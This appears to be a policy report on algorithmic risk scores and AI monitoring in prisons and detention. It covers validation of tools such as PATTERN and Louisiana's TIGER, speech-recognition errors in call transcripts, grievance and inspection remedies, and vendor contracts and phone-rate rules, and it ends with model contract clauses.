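But the reviews may be slowing. The First Step Act calls for one every year, yet as of January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed no revalidation of PATTERN after August 2024. According to GAO, the Justice Department's separate duty to send Congress an annual report on the act expired in 2025. GAO also found that about a quarter of new prisoners in its sample did not get their first risk assessment on time.

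### Ewert v. Canada

American courts rarely ask whether a prison has tested its tools, but Canada's Supreme Court did in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people, because their developers had tested them mainly on other groups.

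Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that a test score counts as information, and that the service had broken this duty. It had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased but kept using them on Indigenous prisoners without finding out whether they were.

Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The court left the burden with the institution that had the data, which matters because a prisoner cannot run a validation study. However, the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, and it neither found the tools inaccurate for Indigenous people nor ordered the service to stop using them. To keep using them, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and change or drop them if the results required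 it.

The ruling's practical effect seems to have been limited. The court's declaration covered only the five tools that Ewert had challenged, and not the Custody Rating Scale, which the Correctional Service uses to help set security levels. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that this scale, together with frequent overrides by staff, put disproportionately many Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security. As with PATTERN, the disproportion doesn't prove that the scale is inaccurate. But it was a good reason to check, and the Supreme Court had told the service four years earlier to check its other tools.

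None of the tools used on Ewert was AI. Applying the ruling to AI extends it only slightly, because a machine-learning score is also information about a prisoner. If the prison service bought a machine-learning tool and never tested it on Indigenous people, it would have trouble explaining how that differed from what it did to Ewert.

### Errors in call transcripts

Call monitoring depends on accurate transcripts. Pullen lists Alabama, Georgia and New York among the states that commonly use speech recognition on prisoners' calls.

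The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, partly because the systems were poor at recognizing the pronunciation of African American English.

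Differences of that size matter for keyword searches. If each word has a separate 35% chance of being transcribed wrongly, a five-word phrase is transcribed correctly about 12% of the time, compared with about 35% at the lower error rate. A search will then miss some real threats by Black callers and flag some harmless remarks that the software mishears as threats.

These numbers are old, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since, so a prison should not assume that its current software makes a third of words unusable. It also should not assume that the gap between groups has closed, because the average can improve while some speakers still do much worse than others. Newer systems can also invent text, which an investigator is less likely to notice than garbled words because it reads normally. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and another team found that about 1% of their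 transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, some of which described violence.

A prison can measure all this cheaply by having people transcribe a few hundred recorded calls, then comparing the tool's error rates across dialects, accents and languages. The recordings need to be real calls, because speech on a noisy prison telephone is harder to transcribe than speech in a research interview.

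### What a validation requirement should contain

Federal agencies already have to test high-impact AI before they use it, but no rule sets a result that the AI must achieve. A useful rule would first make the institution state what the tool predicts, over what period, and at what score staff will act. The institution would then have to publish the four numbers from the example above (how many people the tool rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, missed and rightly left alone), so that anyone could work out what "30% better" means.

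Evaluators should test a tool on the institution's own prisoners, analyse men and women separately, and study the tool as staff use it, including any waiting lists. Staff should make decisions without the score during the test. Besides disciplinary charges, the evaluators should measure outcomes that depend less on who is watching, such as injuries that need hospital treatment. They should not work for the vendor, and ideally not for the prison either. Minnesota hired an outside firm, Zach Hamilton Consulting, for its *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025), which rechecked a risk tool the state had built itself. A department that pays its evaluator still has some influence over the evaluation, but much less than one that evaluates its own tool.

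Measuring a tool's accuracy for a subgroup requires enough people from that subgroup. In the example, the tool identified 35 of 50 violent prisoners. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, and if only five of the 50 came from one ethnic group, the test would provide almost no information about that group. PATTERN's review included 96 Asian women, only one of whom had a violent arrest. An institution with too few cases should pool its data with others or keep collecting. Until it has enough, it should report that it doesn't know whether the tool is accurate for that group, and should not treat the tool as having passed.

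The test also has to be repeated at least once a year, and whenever the vendor changes the software or the prison changes how it runs. For example, a score may stop being accurate when a half-empty prison becomes crowded.

The institution should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool. Michigan calls its pilot a test, but its announcement doesn't define what would count as failing. If the department's 30% means fewer false alarms, it could commit to abandoning the system if, after a year, the new scores wrongly flag about as many people as the old ones would have. It could also set a limit for groups, such as overstating no group's risk by more than five percentage points compared with others who have the same score. Any published limit would be better than none, though the choice of five points here is arbitrary.

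PATTERN's general score would fail that second test for Black men. Switching it off might not help them, because some earn extra credits through their low scores. So a rule for stopping a tool also has to include a replacement. For PATTERN, the department could move the cut-offs, as it did in 2022, or Congress could give the extra five days to everyone who completes the programmes. If a classification system fails, the prison could go back to its previous method while it investigates, and move down anyone who is at a higher level only because of the faulty score.

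## Whether review, complaints and inspection correct mistakes in custody

Even a well-tested tool will be wrong about some of the people it scores. Most rules for AI rely on a person to correct these mistakes. OMB asks federal agencies to offer appeals where appropriate, and the Council of Europe wants human review of decisions that affect prisoners' rights. Appeals and reviews work only if the prisoner learns of the mistake and can reach someone with the power to change the result. In Louisiana, state law takes that power away from the parole board.

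### Louisiana's parole score

Calvin Alexander was due to go before the parole board in September 2024. He was about 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. Under a new law, only low-risk prisoners could seek parole, and a computerised score had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025.

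The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the state corrections department built with researchers at Louisiana State University. It is based on factors including a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Nearly all of these are in the past, and nothing a prisoner does in prison to reform affects the score. Alexander had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise qualify for parole.

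Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, says it was meant to direct counselling and job training to the people most likely to return to prison. The grant record from the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance also describes a tool for re-entry. But before TIGER, Louisiana already used a 13-question risk-scoring tool to help its parole board decide whom to release, according to LSU, and the board had been looking at TIGER scores since 2018.

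The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires a prisoner to have both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote to get parole. Previously, the rating was one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, and a panel could still free someone without it by unanimous vote.

Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar record, was paroled under the old rule. At his hearing in 2021 a board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was. His warden testified that Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. The score left out this relevant information, but the board could act on it, and it voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober, was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. That doesn't prove the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate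 rating never reoffend.

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that it would clear a backlog of unrealistic applications. But the board's reports show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. ProPublica later counted that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. TIGER explains only part of this drop. The same law requires three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one, and Landry appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director also says that reforms in 2017 had already released many of the easier cases. A more direct measure of TIGER's effect is the number of hearings the board cancelled because of the prisoner's score, which was at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024.

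Several legal scholars think the law may breach the US Constitution, which forbids states from increasing punishments retroactively. The Louisiana Legislature has left the score in place, including in *House Bill No. 208* (2025), which tightened disciplinary conditions for other groups of prisoners. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the parole board's power still lay largely with the algorithm. The score now applies to a shrinking group of prisoners, because the state has abolished parole for most offences committed since 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024).

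The corrections secretary could probably soften the rule without a new law. The statute doesn't name TIGER. It requires a low rating on a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the secretary approves, so the secretary could approve one that counts progress in prison. Catalonia has used such a tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that 23 of RisCanvi's 43 inputs can change during a sentence. They also built versions that are more accurate than the current one and in which rehabilitative progress can only lower the risk score.

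### Whether people correct the algorithm

Giving the board back its discretion would help only if its members used it well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for letting a person override a score: the data may contain errors, or the case may be unusual in a way the tool doesn't account for. Experiments and court records can show whether people actually catch such cases, and most of the good evidence is about American judges deciding on bail.

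*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, according to the summary in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The remaining tenth of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

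The judges who did well seem to have used better information. They were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of the field in *Man and Machine*. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The study it describes covered only 62 judges, so this evidence is tentative.

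Results differed for another tool, a bail score called the PSA. The first randomised trial in real courtrooms, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, tested it in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges who did not. The researchers also found that the tool's own recommendations were needlessly harsh more often than the judges' decisions. So a human reviewer may improve on a poor tool but worsen the results of a good one, and an institution can't know which kind of tool it has without tracking results.

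The risk of blame also influences reviewers. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges were lenient 30–40% more often in borderline cases, probably because they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. The same pressure can push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election follow advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A prison officer who reviews a violence score is in a similar position. If the officer moves someone to a lower security level and there is a stabbing, people will ask who approved the move, but keeping a peaceful man in high security for an extra year causes no scandal.

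*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores fell near a boundary between supervision levels. Parole officers departed from the recommended level in about a quarter of these cases. Fewer people were later rearrested when officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, and rearrests did not change significantly when they chose lighter supervision.

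The first result only weakly supports the officers' judgement, because stricter supervision might reduce rearrests whoever receives it. The second is more useful because it suggests that the score had recommended more supervision than some people needed. Officers supervised 941 people less strictly than the score recommended, with no detectable harm. The paper is a draft using data from 2013 to 2015, and one of its two authors works for the agency that supplied the data.

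In Alabama, the parole board's discretion seems to work against people with good scores. *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) describes an ACLU analysis that found opposition at the hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chances, while a low-risk rating made little difference. Applicants could not speak for themselves. Data from Wang (2025), of the Prison Policy Initiative, show that boards in Alabama and West Virginia grant parole far less often than their own guidelines recommend. The ACLU of Alabama has welcomed SB240, a bill that requires the board to give its reasons and lets applicants speak by phone or video.

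None of these studies examined officers reviewing security levels or nurses reviewing suicide flags. Judges generally have more training and independence than either, and often hear from a defence lawyer. If most judges still override badly, a prison should not assume that having a human make the final decision protects prisoners.

### Why mistakes don't become complaints

A prisoner who thinks a decision is wrong normally starts with the prison's grievance system, which involves a form, a written reply and one or more appeals to senior officials. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, American prisoners must finish that process before they can sue in federal court over prison conditions, a requirement known as exhaustion. There is a reasonable case for it, since a prison can correct a wrong date of birth in a day and a court would take months.

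The deadlines are short, however. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner who files a grievance late has not exhausted the grievance process. California's limit in that case was 15 working days. As the Court described Michigan's rules in *Jones v. Bock* (2007), prisoners had two business days after learning of a problem to raise it with staff, and five more to file a form.

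Suppose a prison with rules like these moves a man to a stricter wing in March because his score includes someone else's conviction. Staff tell him only that his level has gone up. His lawyer obtains the score sheet in October, when a complaint about the score may be about seven months late. If he complained in March, it was about the move, and whether that complaint also covers the score depends on how much detail the prison's rules require.

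His one good argument would rest on *Ross v. Blake* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that prisoners need not exhaust a process that is too opaque to use, or that officials block through misrepresentation or intimidation. Hiding the score might qualify, but that would extend *Ross* to a situation the Court never considered. He would also have to win this dispute before a judge looked at the mistake itself. The 1996 act also restricts damages for emotional harm when there is no physical injury, and most wrongful classifications cause none. A court could still order the prison to correct his score.

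Some prisoners are afraid to complain. Kyle Richards, a Michigan prisoner, alleged that a prison employee had sexually harassed him, destroyed his grievances and threatened to kill him. In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether staff had prevented him from exhausting the prison's grievance process, because that dispute overlapped with his main claim. Prisoners may also fear challenging a risk score, because the officers they annoy may write the conduct reports used to calculate the next one.

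Some people can't complete a grievance form without help. Alexander, who can't read or write, had another prisoner read ProPublica's questions to him and write down his answers. Filing a grievance that way would reveal his record and his score to the other prisoner. A detainee who can't read English may also have to choose between not complaining and sharing private information with a helper. The 1996 act generally doesn't apply to people in immigration detention, because they are civil detainees, but many have little time to complain before the government deports them.

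Complaints that succeed can still come too late. A lawsuit filed in Louisiana in August 2026 alleges that the state held Lisa Andres for 101 days after she should have been released. The suit followed a state audit that found prison officials had no adequate way to determine release dates, according to WBRZ's *Lawsuit accuses Louisiana prison system of delaying inmates' release* (2026). The case doesn't involve AI. If Andres wins, the court can award her money for the extra days she was held.

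### Courts, ombudsmen and inspectors

Internal complaints fail so easily that people in custody need someone outside the institution who can find mistakes. The main candidates for this role have quite different powers.

| Outside check | Can it reverse a decision? | Can it find a fault nobody has complained about? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes | Seldom, because someone must bring a case |
| Accreditors | No | Yes, if their standards cover the system |
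| Ombudsmen | Usually they can only recommend | Sometimes |
| Torture-prevention inspectors | No | Yes, through visits and records |

Courts are the strongest check once a case reaches them. One ruling in a class action can help thousands of people who never filed a complaint. In Arkansas, for example, a federal judge blocked practices that denied due process to people facing the loss of their parole (ACLU of Arkansas, *Federal Court Grants Class Certification and Blocks Unconstitutional Arkansas Parole Revocation Practices*). But the US Constitution gives prisoners little protection against ordinary reclassification. Under *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), they can demand a fair procedure only if the change imposes an "atypical and significant hardship". A move up one security level usually doesn't meet that test, but in *Wilkinson v. Austin* (2005) a transfer to Ohio's harshest prison did, so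 prisoners there were entitled to know the factual grounds for the transfer and to answer them.

Courts that hear prisoners' appeals may also defer to the score. Spanish prisons still use a ten-factor risk table from 1993 to decide on temporary release. In 2024 more than 200 provincial court decisions cited the table as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025).

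Accreditors such as the NCCHC check institutions against professional standards. Accreditation is voluntary and the institution pays for it, so an accreditor much stricter than its rivals could lose customers.

Ombudsmen investigate individual complaints for free, but slowly. The ruling on the camera in Miss B's bedroom came about five years after she entered the ward, though the Essex trust then changed its policy for everyone. An ombudsman's office also needs continued funding to survive. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it was eliminating its ombudsman for immigration detention, an office that Congress had created.

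Inspectors can act without a complaint. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture requires states that have joined it to let a UN subcommittee and a national inspection body into any place of detention. The inspectors can interview people in private and see information about their treatment, and the state may not punish anyone for talking to them. The United States has not joined the protocol. The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture has similar powers across the Council's member states, in psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres as well as prisons, and can visit unannounced. Its reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, as most do.

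Both systems predate AI in custody. Their right to see information about how an institution treats people should cover risk scores and alert logs, but that would extend rules written with cells and medical files in mind.

Inspectors could check for overdue risk assessments, which have been common in Catalonia. Prison staff there are supposed to repeat each RisCanvi assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). A prisoner whose behaviour has improved may not know that an old score is holding him back, so he is unlikely to complain. An inspector could ask for a list of overdue assessments and get it the same day. The Catalan Ombudsman's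 *MCPT Annual report 2025* (2025) covers visits by the ombudsman's torture-prevention group, which could request this list.

### The death reviews that ICE removed

An institution can investigate itself honestly and still withhold the findings. When someone dies in immigration detention, ICE's own health service reviews the medical records and staff testimony to judge whether the care was appropriate. Misra (2026) reports in *ICE Deleted Reviews for Deaths in Custody That Cited Shoddy Medical Care* that ICE posted eight such reviews of deaths in 2025 in its online records library on 25 September 2026, and that they were gone four days later.

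The reviews frankly documented departures from safe standards of care in at least six of the eight cases. Staff had mismanaged medication, skipped physical examinations, ignored laboratory orders and delayed treatment. Lorenzo Antonio Batrez Vargas, aged 32, arrived at a detention centre in Arizona with dizziness, blurred vision and test results that pointed to uncontrolled diabetes. He then caught Covid-19, for which staff gave him a single dose of acetaminophen. When an X-ray showed signs of pneumonia, they gave him antibiotics that did not match federal guidelines.

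ICE took the documents down shortly after a lawyer for Misra, who is suing for government records, noticed them. ICE did not immediately respond to her questions, so its reason is unknown. The public can still read the reviews because web archives had saved copies.

ICE's reviewers found the failures, and the agency then decided who could learn about them. As far as the reviews show, AI played no part in these deaths, but an agency would have the same control over an AI system's error log. A prison could audit its own suicide alerts thoroughly and still keep the results from families and courts.

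Freedom of information requests can slowly get round this. American Oversight's *Records Raise Questions About Medical Treatment and Conditions in Immigration Detention Facilities* (2026) uses data from one such request, covering 233,772 claims for outside medical care of people in immigration custody in 2025. The claims include 520 for heart attacks, but the data can't show whether staff called an ambulance in time. The ACLU has used similar requests to gather material for its *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, which is meant to check whether Louisiana's models treat groups equitably. Both efforts depend on what agencies recorded and either agreed or were forced to release.

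### What a working remedy needs

Under Louisiana's 2024 law, the parole board must give victims and prosecutors 90 days' written notice of a hearing, and its decision is void if it fails to do so. A victim's representative, the district attorney or the attorney general may appeal, and the appeal suspends the prisoner's release until a court has ruled. Victims have a fair claim to that protection, but the law offers nothing comparable to a prisoner who disputes a risk score.

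It would not be hard to adapt. Ninety days before a parole hearing, the prison would give the prisoner the score, the facts behind it and the software version, and have someone read them aloud to a man like Alexander. The time limit for a challenge would start that day, even if the prison had been using the score for years. Staff would have perhaps two weeks to answer, and the hearing would stay scheduled in the meantime.

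Review deadlines have to fit the decision. Two weeks is reasonable for reviewing a parole score, but someone held in a bare cell because of a suicide flag needs to see a clinician within hours.

Reviewers must be able to change the outcome as well as correct the information behind a score. No one has reported an error in the history TIGER used for Alexander, so a reviewer who only checked the inputs would have confirmed the score and sent him back to his cell. He needed someone who could consider what the tool ignored, including his age, his eyesight and his classes. Since most of the bail judges used that kind of discretion badly, reviewers should record why they depart from a score, and the department should track the results so that it can learn from reviewers who do better than the tool.

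Officials will sometimes be right that giving full reasons could expose an informant or help prisoners evade monitoring. The prison could then give the prisoner a summary and show the rest to the reviewer, who should not report to the warden. Cost is also a fair concern, and some cases may not need a hearing. Singh and Castillo found that equally good models can give the same person different risk ratings, and they propose using the lowest rating for each prisoner. Under that policy, nobody would lose a parole hearing just because the state picked one acceptable model over another.

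An outside body should receive the logs automatically, so that an institution can't withdraw them later. This matters most for people who never complain. If one man's score includes a stranger's conviction because two files were merged, the same fault may affect hundreds of others, and an inspector with the logs could find them all.

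## Whether contracts can hold vendors to the rules

An outside inspector can read an AI system's logs only if the vendor has to hand them over, which usually depends on the contract. OMB memo M-25-22 tells federal agencies to include testing and limits on data use in their contracts. Such terms do little if the agency doesn't want them or won't penalise a vendor that breaks them. Prison phone companies sell much of the AI monitoring used in custody, and buyers have often had a financial reason to side with the vendor.

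### Who chooses the company and who pays

A sheriff who picks a jail's phone company normally gives it an exclusive contract, and prisoners or their families then pay for the calls. For years the company could also pay the sheriff's office a share of the revenue, known as a site commission. Suppose one company offers calls at 10 cents a minute with no commission, while another charges 20 cents and gives the county 8. Families would choose the first company, but the county earns more from the second. (The prices are invented.)

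Vendors also used to give jails call-monitoring technology as a kickback, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*. A jail that gets monitoring this way has little reason to ask whether it works. The Bureau of Prisons has more reason to ask, because it has to pay for its $106 million LeoTech contract.

Two large companies, Securus and ViaPath (formerly GTL), hold many of the phone and tablet contracts. Other prison technology has more sellers, and Eiger and colleagues found that most of the 53 companies in their catalogue have no ownership ties to one another. But a phone company already holds the recordings used to train call-analysis software, which gives it an advantage over new competitors.

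Baxter County, Arkansas, is an extreme case of a buyer whose interests differed from those of the people it held. Securus sent the sheriff's office a percentage of the fees it collected each month, according to Prison Legal News. In 2024 federal regulators voted to ban commissions and lower prices, and in response Sheriff John Montgomery shut off the jail's phones on 30 March 2025. *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) describes a father of three who spent three months in the jail awaiting trial from December 2025. His two younger children had no contact with him, because the jail also bars visitors under seven. By the time he arrived, the regulators had postponed the new rules, so the sheriff could have restored the old prices and commission, but the phones stayed off.

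### Securus's AI and the calls that trained it

Securus has used its recordings to build AI that looks for crimes people are planning. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that the company began this work in 2023 and trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. According to Scripps News, Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told the magazine that the tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". The software analyses phone and video calls, texts and emails, and flags suspicious passages for human review. Investigators can use it on particular prisoners' conversations or on a random selection. Securus had been piloting it for about a year but would not say where.

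Bianca Tylek, who runs Worth Rises, a group that campaigns against companies profiting from prisons, objected that people on calls are warned about the recording but not told that their conversation may train an AI model. She added that in most states they also pay for the calls. When the magazine asked whether prisoners could keep their recordings out of the training data, Securus did not answer directly. It said that it uses the training to find broad patterns, not to target individuals, and that each institution sets its own recording policy.

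Prisons record calls for security, but that doesn't justify using the recordings to build a product. Some of the prisoners recorded will have since been released, and the recordings may also include calls to lawyers, as those stolen from Securus in 2015 did.

Elder said the company's monitoring had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, and to identify staff who smuggle contraband. But Securus gave the magazine no example of a case uncovered by the new AI models. The models may still work, and the company may be unable to discuss open investigations, but a buyer should ask for more evidence. As with suicide alerts, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if nothing happens afterwards, so the contract would have to define a correct flag before the pilot starts. It could require two reviewers to judge a sample of calls without knowing which ones the software had flagged,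 and compare their judgments with the software's flags.

### How families pay for monitoring

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, caps the per-minute price of calls for prisoners and their families. Roughly, it divides the companies' total costs by the number of minutes and sets the cap near the result. Whether families pay for monitoring therefore depends partly on which costs the FCC counts. The Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the FCC to consider the costs of security measures "necessary to provide" the service.

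In 2024 the FCC sorted security spending into seven categories and asked whether each was "used and useful", meaning that it went into providing the calls customers were paying for. It found that only helping with lawful wiretaps and keeping the communications secure met this test. It left the other five categories (call recording, call monitoring, voice biometrics, support for law enforcement and a miscellaneous category) out of its low estimate of costs but kept them in its high estimate, and set each cap between the two.

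The FCC's 2024 rules would have lowered the caps on phone rates from 14 cents a minute to 6 in prisons and from 16 cents to 6 in large jails, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules*. The FCC delayed the new caps in June 2025 and, under new leadership, replaced them in October through its order *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025).

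| | 2024 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Security costs in the low estimate | Two of seven categories | All seven |
| Minutes used in the calculation | All minutes | Only minutes that someone pays for |
| Charge for the jail's or prison's own costs | No separate charge | Up to 2 cents a minute on top of the cap |
| Site commissions on calls | Banned | Banned, from 6 April 2026 |

Leaving free minutes out of the calculation raises prices. Free minutes made up 7.8% of the total, so dividing the same costs by the other 92.2% increases the average cost per minute by about 8.5%. The increase was far larger for some services at some sizes of jail.

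Security costs matter more. Companies reported $569.9 million of them, 34.4% of all reported costs, but did not report them consistently. Apart from the two largest, whose share the FCC redacted, the companies together classified only about 3.3% of the relevant expenses as security. The FCC treated such disparities as a flaw in its data and decided to count everything until it had better figures. The gap might also mean the biggest companies supply far more monitoring than a phone service needs, which would be a reason not to charge callers for all of it.

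The FCC's other reason was that low caps could leave prisoners with no calls at all. One company said it had withdrawn from four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico, and others reported that facilities had given up security tools they could no longer afford. The Prison Policy Initiative objects that neither the companies nor the FCC published data to support these claims. Prison Legal News had seen evidence of lost service at only one jail, in Baxter County.

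The 2025 order raised the caps by as much as 83%, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*, which cites a Worth Rises estimate that families will pay $215 million a year more than under the 2024 rates. A later order, the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2026), gives the example of a large jail where Securus charged $5 for a 20-minute video call. The new cap lowers that to $3.80, compared with $2.20 under the 2024 cap.

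So far the caps rest mainly on what companies spent in 2022, before Securus started building its AI. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau and Office of Economics and Analytics Seek Comment* (2026), a June notice, proposes basing permanent caps on spending in 2025, when Securus was piloting the models. If the FCC keeps counting all security costs, callers could pay for software trained on their own conversations. The proposal would at least make companies list each security measure separately and state how much of its cost belongs to phone calls, video calls and other products. Anyone with access to those figures would know how much a particular AI tool adds to the price of a call.

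A federal appeals court upheld the ban on commissions in October 2026, according to UCC Media Justice, an advocacy group that had supported the 2024 rules. The court has yet to decide whether the FCC may make callers pay for so much security, and expects to hear arguments next year. The ban covers only phone and video calls. The FCC doesn't regulate the price of text messages, films or music on a tablet, so a company can still share revenue from those with a prison. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner who voted against the 2025 order, also thinks one of its footnotes could let some commissions on calls continue.

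Ending commissions doesn't necessarily lead buyers to criticize their suppliers. In June 2026 another phone company, NCIC, asked the FCC to let it charge more than the new caps at some facilities it serves. A Georgia sheriff wrote in support, Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails* reports. The sheriff may be right that small rural jails cost more to serve, but nobody on the buyer's side of that dispute argued for a lower price.

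### What health care contracts have achieved

Governments have much longer experience of enforcing contracts with prison health companies. These contracts often set staffing levels and let the government deduct money for unfilled shifts. If the deduction is too small, the company can still profit from leaving posts empty. For example, again using invented figures, if a nurse costs $10,000 a month and the penalty for an empty post is $6,000, the company saves $4,000 by not hiring anyone. An AI vendor would have the same incentive not to investigate errors if the fine were less than the cost of investigating.

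Arizona had unusually detailed standards for prison medical care. Corizon, then one of the largest prison health companies, took over that care in 2013. Prisoners had already sued over its quality, and the state settled by promising to meet more than 100 performance measures, such as how soon a patient sees a nurse. Monitors checked samples of medical records against these measures. In June 2018 a federal magistrate judge held the state in contempt and fined it about $1.4 million, or $1,000 for each of more than 1,400 failures over three months.

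The judge could do this because Arizona had made its promises to the prisoners. If the measures had appeared only in the state's contract with Corizon, the state could have overlooked the failures. But the fines did not fix the care. Arizona replaced Corizon in 2019 and its successor in 2022, and a judge still had to order a receiver to take over in 2026. Measurement and penalties can expose a failure without fixing it, especially when the next company faces the same shortage of nurses and much the same budget.

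A company can also avoid paying for past harm. In 2022 Corizon used a Texas law to split itself in two. Its active contracts went to a company that trades as YesCare, while many of the lawsuits stayed with a shell called Tehum Care Services. Tehum filed for bankruptcy in February 2023, which stopped injured prisoners and bereaved families from pursuing their cases against it. Two years later a court approved a $75 million settlement for Tehum's creditors. People with injury claims, some of whom had waited years, could share the money with many others or opt out and keep suing.

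Wellpath, another large prison health company, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024. The court paused lawsuits against it and, for a time, many claims against the counties and staff whom prisoners had sued alongside it. Wellpath left bankruptcy in May 2025 and stayed in business. Its earlier victims had to seek payment from a trust with limited funds.

A company's promise to compensate people for its mistakes is worth little if it has no money when they claim. Many AI vendors are smaller than Corizon was, and one faulty model could bring claims from dozens of institutions at once. Bankruptcy still has a legitimate purpose, because a prison health company that simply collapsed would leave patients without nurses and creditors with even less.

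### When changing vendors hurts prisoners

A buyer's strongest threat is to switch vendors, but prisoners may lose their purchases and messages if it does. *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts* (Quandt, 2026) describes the case of Michelle Shoemaker, a prisoner in Tennessee. She spent more than $1,000 on songs and games for a tablet from JPay, which belongs to the same group as Securus. The tablet also held hundreds of emails and photographs, including the last words her mother wrote to her. In March 2025 the state confiscated the tablet because it had signed a new contract with ViaPath, and nothing was transferred to the new device.

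Monitoring software can create a similar trap. If a jail buys its phone service and call analysis in one package, it may have to cancel the phone service to get rid of faulty AI. A sheriff would hesitate to do that, and the vendor knows it. The jail should therefore be able to switch off the AI at no charge and keep the phone service.

### Model clauses

The clauses below address these failures and others in custody. They would suit a state prison system or a large county, and most would also work for a hospital.

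| Subject | Clause | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor may not use recordings, messages, voiceprints or health data to build or improve a product unless everyone they concern has separately agreed. Refusing carries no penalty. | Securus's use of prisoners' calls |
| Accuracy | Before live use and every year, an evaluator whom the vendor did not choose tests the system on local data. The buyer publishes how many people it rightly flagged, wrongly flagged and missed. | Michigan's unexplained 30% |
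| Audit | An outside inspector receives the logs automatically, with the software version, and may test the system at any time. | ICE's withdrawn death reviews |
| Incidents | Within 72 hours, the vendor reports any data leak, missed emergency or error that affected someone's custody to the buyer, the inspector and the person affected. | The leak of lawyers' calls |
| Subcontractors | The vendor names every company that handles the data, binds each to the same terms and is liable for what they do. | Call analysis that passes through several companies |
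| Updates | New functions stay off until they pass the accuracy test. | Monitoring that spreads to new subjects |
| Deletion | When the contract ends, people receive their messages, photographs and purchases in a usable form. The vendor then deletes its copies, and any model trained in breach of the contract. | Tennessee's change of tablets |
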